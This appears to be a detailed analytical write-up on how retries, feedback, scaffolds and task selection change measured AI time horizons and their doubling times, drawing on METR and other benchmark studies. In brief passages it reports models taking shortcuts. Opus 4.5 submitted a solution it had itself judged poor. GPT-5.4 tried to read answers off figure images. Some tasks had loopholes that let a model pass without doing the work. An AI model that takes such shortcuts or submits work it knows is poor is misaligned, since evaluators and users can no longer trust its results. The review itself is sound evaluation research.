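Resubmission raised success on every benchmark, including the two that gained almost nothing from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 90% of the gain came within the first three or four answers, after which models mostly repeated earlier answers. Reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 answers on HLE. On TerminalBench, it took 14 answers without feedback and five with feedback.

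Feedback had a statistically significant effect on only two benchmarks, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was larger on HLE, where feedback nearly tripled the gain from resubmission. Part of the HLE gain may come from guessing. The experiment excluded multiple-choice questions because a model could try each option in turn, but a model could do much the same when the answer is a small whole number.

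Newer models tended to gain less from resubmission on HLE and TerminalBench and somewhat more on HealthBench, while SWE-Bench Pro showed no trend. All correlations with release date were between -0.47 and 0.47, which is weak evidence with six models. Resubmission clearly changes score levels, but these data don't show a consistent effect on the growth rate.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

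An evaluator can also let a model start afresh. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Splitting a fixed token budget across ten attempts gives each a tenth of the tokens, which lowers p and counteracts the gain the formula predicts from more attempts. Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, where models answer from knowledge and reasoning without tools. On the other three benchmarks, where a model has to work step by step in a computing environment, it took at least five million tokens for ten attempts to overtake one.

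HealthBench's gain of 28 points is probably too high. An AI judge grades its answers, and McFadyen and colleagues found that the differences between this judge's scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where they set the pass mark at 0.38. They argue that the errors cancel because upward and downward errors are equally common. That holds for an average score, but pass@k keeps the best of several results, so upward errors raise it more than downward errors lower it. If the errors followed a bell curve, an answer that deserved a score 0.24 below the pass mark would pass about 16% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 82% of the time. The judge's errors on the same question tend to be correlated, which makes the real distortion smaller. HLE does not have this problem, since its judge accepted only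 one of 2,186 wrong answers.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. The correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench. Six models in random order would produce a correlation of −0.73 or lower about 3% of the time. The agreement among benchmarks adds some support, but less than five separate experiments would, because all five results come from the same six models.

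A smaller gain in percentage points does not by itself imply a slope effect on time horizons. If retries raise an old model from 40% to 60% and a new one from 80% to 90%, the new model gains half as many points, but the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25 for both. On logistic curves with the same steepness β, multiplying the odds by the same factor also lengthens both horizons by the same factor, which is a level effect. This arithmetic can't explain the cases in which splitting the budget hurt. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. In these cases the protocol does put newer models at a disadvantage, although the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems.

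The 2026 paper *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* proposes a measure that separates the number of attempts from the length of each attempt. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. If it rises with T, the agent gains something from working longer that more attempts of the same length would not recover.

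Long attempts also have limits. *When Agents Slow Down* compares them with independent sampling on tasks with open-ended scores. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one set of independent samples is ten times as large as another, its best sample has ten-to-one odds of beating the smaller set's best, so independent sampling always gains 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Near 100 million tokens, all four agent systems in the study gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

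### What four attempts do to a time horizon

The strict counterpart of pass@k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in customer service, introduced this measure as pass^k ("pass hat k").

Evaluators estimate both quantities from repeated runs of the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard estimate of pass@k as the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. For example, ten runs with five successes can form 210 sets of four. Five of those sets contain only failures and five contain only successes, so the estimates are 97.6% for at least one success in four and 2.4% for four successes in four. Putting p = 0.5 into the formulas instead gives 94% and 6%, but these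 estimates are biased because 0.5 is an estimate too.

To see what retries would do to a time horizon, set pass@4 to one half. The success rate needed from a single attempt is then p = 1 − (1/2)^(1/4), or about 16%. By the formula for horizons at other success thresholds, the task length at which a model has this success rate is

h(1/0.159 − 1)^(1/β) = h · 5.3^(1/β)

With β = 1, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds lengthens a 50% horizon by a factor of 5.3, from one hour to 5.3 hours, for example. Requiring all four attempts to succeed shortens the horizon by the same factor, so one hour becomes 11 minutes. Each attempt must then succeed 84% of the time for all four to succeed half the time.

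This is a level effect only if β is the same for old and new models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's run-by-run data and found 1/β to be 1.107 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.649 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten months later. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that four attempts give a factor of 6.3 for o3 and 15.6 for Opus 4.6. The first three rows of the table show how this difference would change a doubling time calculated from these two models alone.

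| Rule | o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.1 hours | 11 hours | 5.5 months |
| At least one success in four, independent attempts | 20 hours | 172 hours | 3.2 months |
| Four successes in four, independent attempts | 30 minutes | 43 minutes | 19 months |
| Four successes in four, allowing for differences between tasks | 1.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.6 months |

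The middle rows are open to doubt for two reasons. The difference in β may be noise, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all models predicted unseen results better than separate values did on 11 of 12 measures. The formulas also treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if that were true, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

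Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks of a certain length, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that four attempts would raise this to 94%. But retries can't help on tasks it never solves, so the true figure is 65%. All four attempts would succeed on 35% of the tasks, while the formula predicts 6%.

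Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría directly measured the effect of requiring four successes and found that it shortened METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average, well below 5.3. Zhao's statistical model lets difficulty vary among tasks of the same length. In that model, this much agreement between runs implies that requiring just one success in four would only about double the horizon if β = 1.

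The last row of the table uses Zhao's separate estimates for the two models. With these, the strict rule shortens o3's horizon by a factor of 2.04 and Opus 4.6's by 2.09, so the doubling time hardly changes. Zhao's 95% intervals are wide and include factors from about 1.5 to more than 3 for either model. Still, the large slope effect in the middle rows comes from assuming independence, and the repeated runs give little support for that assumption.

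### A checker or a single answer

The right retry rule depends on what happens to a wrong answer. Pass@k suits work in which success can be checked reliably, for example by a test program or a proof checker, and failed attempts matter little. It suits attempts to break into a network, because a successful break-in is obvious. Feedback during the attempt is realistic in the same settings.

Someone who asks a medical question and gets one reply has no such checker, so the relevant rate is p, measured on the model's final answer. METR's trend also follows p, because METR gives no credit for the best of several runs. If a model could pick out its own best answer, p would move closer to pass@k. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that an AI selector can recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. But in Princeton's tracker of agent reliability, models have not become better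 at distinguishing the tasks they will get right from those they will get wrong, even though their average confidence now matches their accuracy more closely.

The all-k rule suits a company that repeatedly handles the same kind of request and can't tolerate occasional failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the best all-20 score, at 48%. The choice of rule also changes how models rank. GPT-6 Astra was fifth by average success but second by the all-20 rule.

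It could also change the growth rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose. Its measure is broader than the all-k rule because it includes how consistently an agent acts and uses resources from run to run. McFadyen and colleagues used a narrower measure, how often a model solves the tasks within its reach, and found that newer models had improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. A forecast of when AI can take over customer service would need a trend fitted to all-k scores, which evaluators could calculate from the repeated runs they already have.

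## Scaffolds: the same model run by different software

Switching the scaffold, the software that runs a model's commands, can change the model's score by anywhere from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Two leading commercial scaffolds, however, made no detectable difference to METR's time horizons. Few comparisons include enough generations of models to show whether the scaffold also changes the growth rate, and those that do have conflicting results.

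### What a scaffold does on one task

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scaffold with the usual parts. The prompt tells the model that it is working alone on a Linux machine, with no user to help, and that it should reason before each command. The model's tools are a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor.

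The prompt can include a short example in which the model counts the days since 2 April 2019. It first writes a command that prints the current date, enclosed in tags that the scaffold recognises. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, 25 July 2024, to the conversation. The model then writes a short program to subtract the dates, and the scaffold adds the result, 1941. Finally, the model puts this number between tags that mark a submission, and the attempt ends.

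Repairing software takes many more rounds, and the conversation may outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. This scaffold then deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions, so the model can lose its record of what it has already tried. The scaffold also stops any attempt that reaches 50 messages or two million tokens.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds. ReAct is a loop like the one above, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action.

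### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for everyday work. Both tools have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists, and each company has optimised its tool for its own models. Some readers therefore suspected that METR's scaffolds made models look weaker than they were.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds on the task suite METR had introduced in January. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Its January estimates of the 50% horizon were 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 (interval about 3 to 12 hours) and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 (interval about 2 to 8 hours).

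METR compared the scaffolds by recalculating the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, Codex's horizon was about one standard error shorter than Triframe's. Neither difference is statistically significant. However, the percentages don't measure the size of the differences, and a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

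Preliminary results had favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, so METR compared each commercial tool with the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model. METR also checked whether the commercial tools needed more tokens, but raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial tools didn't do better. Their developers built them mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its adaptation of the two tools was rough and that prompting the models not to give up early might help moderately.

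### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

Other tests have found bigger effects. Epoch AI's newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* goes through the settings that can change a score. The table gives its main examples, including two from model developers.

| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
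| Prompt and randomness of the output | GPQA-Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions | 74% to 80% for one open model, within chance variation |
| Interface for sending requests | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Interface for sending requests | τ-bench | 23 points (MiniMax's figure) |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA-Diamond | Differences for every open model tested |

Many companies run open models on their own servers, and some cut answers short or return errors. Epoch AI considers these hosting problems the largest source of mistakes in evaluations. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent test, especially for weaker models.

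The effect of a scaffold depends on the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another.

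Estimates of how much the scaffold affects coding scores vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. If about half the attempts succeeded, the standard deviation was about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models.

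Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. A token budget that is generous in one scaffold may therefore be tight in another.

### Gains without retraining

Because scaffolds are separate from the model, people can improve them after training ends. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other additions to existing models, and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

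In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Their forecast based on 17 models in the simple scaffold was 54% for January 2026 and reached 90% in January 2028. Adding the leading public results raised the January 2026 forecast to 87% and moved the 90% date to March 2026, 22 months earlier. Because the public results came from different scaffolds, the second forecast's growth rate included progress in both models and software.

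*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compiles published scores for many pairs of models and scaffolds. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, and 80.9% in Anthropic's own scaffold. The gap was about 4 points, compared with 33 in the forecasts. The forecast for simple scaffolds was more than 20 points too low, partly because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

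Newer models may do much of what elaborate scaffolds once did for them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 58 chains of coding requests in mini-SWE-agent and in three richer scaffolds. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant gain from the richer scaffold, and five showed a significant loss. Command-line tasks are an exception. On TerminalBench 2.0, Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58% to 76% depending on the scaffold. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points.

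### Two opposite biases in the trend

The choice of scaffold can bias the slope in either direction. Older models can look weaker than they are in software written for newer ones, for example because they never learned the scaffold's command format. This lowers the start of the trend and makes it too steep.

METR ran into this problem with its oldest models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold handles tools, so METR did not retest them in January 2026 and kept their old estimates in its long-run trend. The estimated horizon rose by 11.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3. If an unsuitable scaffold had cut GPT-2's estimated horizon to a quarter of its proper value, the real rise would be 9.7 doublings, and the doubling time between these two models would be about 20% longer. METR's trend since 2023 excludes these three models. Among later models, GPT-4o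 and o3 scored significantly lower after METR moved to new evaluation infrastructure, while three others, two of them newer, did not.

New models can also look too weak if their developers trained them to work in one tool and evaluators test them in another. This lowers the latest scores and flattens the trend. Hosting problems have the same effect for open models. Epoch AI found that outside companies ran a newer model noticeably worse than an established one.

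If every model ran in its developer's latest tool, the measured trend would still include progress in the tools. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids commercial tools because nobody can reproduce earlier scores once a new release changes the tool.

The clearest sign of flattening comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, compares Claude Code with CORE-Agent, the scaffold the team had used for all models.

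| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

A straight line fitted to these scores rises by 1.5 points a month with CORE-Agent and 5.2 with Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

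Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists only one run for each score. With 45 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so only the gap for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain. The benchmark also had grading errors, and correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

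Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repeated the comparison on 39 tasks after correcting errors and removing shortcuts. The gap for Opus 4.5 shrank to three tasks, with scores of 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. The newer Opus 4.6 scored higher in CORE-Agent (100%) than in Claude Code (92%). But GPT-5.4, released about a month after Opus 4.6, scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex. In CORE-Agent it often tried to read answers off images of figures, which it almost never did in Codex. These gaps depend more on how well the model and scaffold match than on the model's age.

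Guo and colleagues' compilation allows two more comparisons between model generations. The table shows how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew from an older model to a newer one in each of two scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Models | Growth in one scaffold | Growth in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, before corrections | Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 | 1.5 times (CORE-Agent) | 4.0 times (Claude Code) |
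| TerminalBench 2.0 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 2.2 times (Terminus 2) | 1.7 times (Codex) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | 1.7 times (mini-SWE-agent) | 1.5 times (SWE-agent with extra tools) |

On TerminalBench, growth was slower in the developer's own tool, the opposite of the CORE-Bench result. A developer's tool also isn't always best for its models. Opus 4.6 had its lowest TerminalBench score in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. These results come from leaderboard entries with different settings, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

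*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) separates a scaffold's average effect on all models from its effects on particular models. The average effect cancels when models are compared, as a level effect does. The model-specific effects can change the ranking, and would change the slope if they rose or fell with release date. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings ranged from 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty. Adding tasks would do little to make the rankings more reliable, because it doesn't average out differences between scaffolds. The analysis did not include release dates, so it can't show whether scaffolds change the slope.

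None of these studies fits a doubling time to the same models in two scaffolds. METR's tests come closest, because its earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from commercial tools. These models were released between February and November 2025, and there is no sign that the advantage of commercial tools grew over that period. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be better suited to Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

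That limit suggests roughly how much scaffolds could change the slope. Suppose METR's scaffolds had no effect on measured horizons two years ago but now halve them, and the measured horizon doubled every four months in between. The real horizon would then have doubled seven times instead of six, or once every 3.4 months. The trend would be 17% steeper, compared with the 60% that AISI found when it raised the token budget.

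## Task selection: METR's three task suites

METR has measured time horizons on an original task suite from March 2025, an enlarged one from January 2026, and one with much longer tasks from November 2026. For models released since 2023, the trend is 26% steeper on the enlarged suite than on the original, while the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both. Most of the difference since 2023 comes from the change in tasks, not from the new testing software that METR introduced at the same time.

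### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 66 very short software tasks from SWAA, 157 longer tasks from HCAST and five machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR started with the original 170 tasks, added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The two suites have 102 identical tasks, fewer than half of the new total.

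The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the enlarged suite. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest. ErnestScribbler found that errors in task lengths affect individual horizons more than the doubling time.

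METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The table compares the doubling times for the same periods, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
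| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are comparable only within a row, because the starting date affects them more than the suite does. On the original suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Comparing the 2025 paper's seven-month doubling time with a recent figure of four months therefore means comparing different periods as well as different tasks.

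The result since 2019 could not have changed much, because the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still determine the early end of a line that spans almost seven years.

For models since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the original suite's 95% interval. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new sample of tasks, and about two thirds of the enlarged suite's tasks came from the original. With so much overlap, the 34-day shift is larger than chance in task selection would usually produce.

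The two lines since 2023 also use slightly different sets of models. One can check whether this matters by using only the seven models for which METR lists both old and new estimates.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min |
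| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min |

Straight lines fitted to these seven models give doubling times of 174 days on the original suite and 138 days on the enlarged one. The 21% drop matches the one in METR's full comparison, so the choice of models explains almost none of it.

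The two versions of GPT-4 account for nearly all of the drop. Without them, the doubling time for the five models from 2025 is 122 days on the original suite and 118 on the enlarged one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of the older models and raised those of the 2025 models, but among the 2025 models the size of the increase has little relation to release date. The protocol effect therefore looks more like a single step between generations than a steady drift. A forecast fitted only to the 2025 models would barely depend on the suite, but it would rest on five models released within nine months.

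### Tasks or infrastructure

In January, METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR ran three models on both suites in both systems, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. The last column shows the doubling time implied by GPT-4o and o3 alone, two models released 11 months apart.

| Tasks and system | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Implied doubling time |
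|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 min | 56 min | 94 min | 101 days |
| Original tasks, Inspect | 6.0 min | 59 min | 78 min | 91 days |
| Enlarged suite, Vivaria | 6 min | 56 min | 116 min | 79 days |
| Enlarged suite, Inspect | 5 min | 57 min | 119 min | 74 days |

Changing only the tasks makes growth between GPT-4o and o3 27% faster, and changing only the infrastructure makes it 10% faster. This fits METR's conclusion that the horizons changed mainly because of the tasks and random variation between runs, and that the infrastructure contributed relatively little. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on two models and METR rounds the horizons on the enlarged suite to whole minutes.

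The March 2023 version of GPT-4 provides cleaner evidence. METR used Vivaria to test it on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the model, so the 35% fall in its horizon can't come from the move to Inspect.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as is natural when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule. Benchmark developers can also introduce bias because they mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. METR says it tries to make such tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges possible selection bias. If developers choose long tasks partly because current models fail them, those models' measured horizons will be too low, and the next generation will seem to improve faster than it did.

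### Why a few tasks can decide a horizon

The enlarged suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks in each. The tasks range in length from one second to just under 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings, so each doubling has fewer than five families on average. When METR fits a model's success curve, it weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

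This weighting prevents large families from dominating, but it can't correct for kinds of task missing at a given length. Suppose three hypothetical models, released a year apart, can do software tasks of up to 1, 4 and 16 hours. In a second kind of work, they manage only tasks one eighth as long. The maximum task length doubles every six months in both kinds of work. Suppose also that a suite has only software tasks below four hours and only the second kind of work above that. The newest model can do tasks of the second kind only up to two hours long, so it fails everything above four hours. The measured horizons are 1, 4 and 4 hours, and a line fitted to them has a doubling time of 12 months instead of six.

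METR's real suite has a similar uneven patch at shorter task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using results from 26 models. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

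METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and the frontier crossed this flat stretch between the two. Some of the fast growth in that period may come from the mix of tasks, because a modest improvement was enough to lengthen the horizon several times over. This effect ends once horizons exceed half an hour. If the curve stays close to a straight line for longer tasks, the flat stretch can't explain the continued fast growth since then.

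### Leaving out the public tasks

The prompts and solutions of 34 tasks in the enlarged suite are public, including all five RE-Bench problems. METR asks developers not to train on them, but a model trained on them anyway would score too high. METR checked for this by recalculating the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

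RE-Bench accounts for almost all of this fall. On four of its five problems, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems are about optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks. METR therefore considers the high scores legitimate and sees the result as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

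On this reading, the 12-hour and 7-hour figures are both reasonable, but for different mixes of work. An employer with many optimisation problems might prefer the 12-hour figure. Neither figure is precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 on the full suite. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

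The effect on the growth rate depends on how many other models are in the fit. Fitting the seven models in the earlier table plus Opus 4.6 at 12 hours gives a doubling time of 133 days. Lowering Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, with the other horizons unchanged, lengthens it only to 138 days. If the fit starts in 2025, the same correction lengthens the doubling time from 107 days to 128, because there are fewer other points to offset an error in the newest one. A handful of RE-Bench problems can therefore change a short-run trend by about as much as the whole January revision changed the trend since 2023.

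At 80% success, horizons generally changed more when METR removed the public tasks, and most recent models' horizons fell. That would flatten the 80% trend if older models lost less.

### Other domains and messier work

In 2025, METR applied its method to domains outside its own suites and found that horizons varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

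The growth rates differed less. METR describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, so the domain seems to affect mainly the level of the time horizon. Even so, a difference in level alone can mean a long delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons in both software and computer use doubled every 131 days, computer use would reach any given horizon 1.9 to 2.4 years after software did.

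However, growth rates differ across tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about half that on METR's own tasks, and Lyptus Research found a doubling time in cybersecurity nearly twice the 89 days on METR's enlarged suite. Other differences in protocol may explain part of these gaps, but a doubling time measured on one set of tasks can evidently be wrong by a factor of two for another.

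If a model's success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, there is no particular length at which it drops to 50%, and so no time horizon. This may be the case for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and METR has no explanation for this.

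Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, while ordinary jobs often involve other people, background knowledge and standards that no program can check. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, rather than by someone who already knows the project. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite.

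This disadvantage may be larger for newer models. Developers train them extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards correct results. Any task that a program can score can also serve as training material. To avoid overstating how well models do in practice, METR would have to build automatically scored tasks more realistic than the developers' own, and it considers this hard. If training improves performance on clean tasks faster than on messy ones, the trend measured on clean tasks will be steeper than the trend in ordinary work.

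### Longer tasks and judgment: the November 2026 suite

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite, whose limit is 16 hours, soon had the same problem. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has longer tasks and focuses on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

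In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or one working week. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, although she did not take the exact number literally.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, looks like faster growth than the enlarged suite's 131 days for models since 2023 but slower growth than its 89 days for models since 2024. Only a comparison over the same dates and models can show whether the longer tasks changed the slope.

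Adding longer tasks can distort the measured trend when older models' horizons come from short tasks and newer models' horizons come from long ones. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, but the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same human length and halve the newest model's measured horizon. An evaluator who compares that model with the best model from a year earlier, measured on the old tasks, will find only 2.3 doublings and report a doubling time of 5.1 months. Over three years, the same halving would give a doubling time of 4.0 months. Running the same models on both suites, as METR did in January, reveals such a shift as long as some models are neither too weak for the new tasks nor too strong for the old ones.

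It is also less clear what a very long task should be. The tasks in METR's earlier suites are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it could not answer this question from its data. Different reasonable ways of extending the suite could therefore produce quite different trends.

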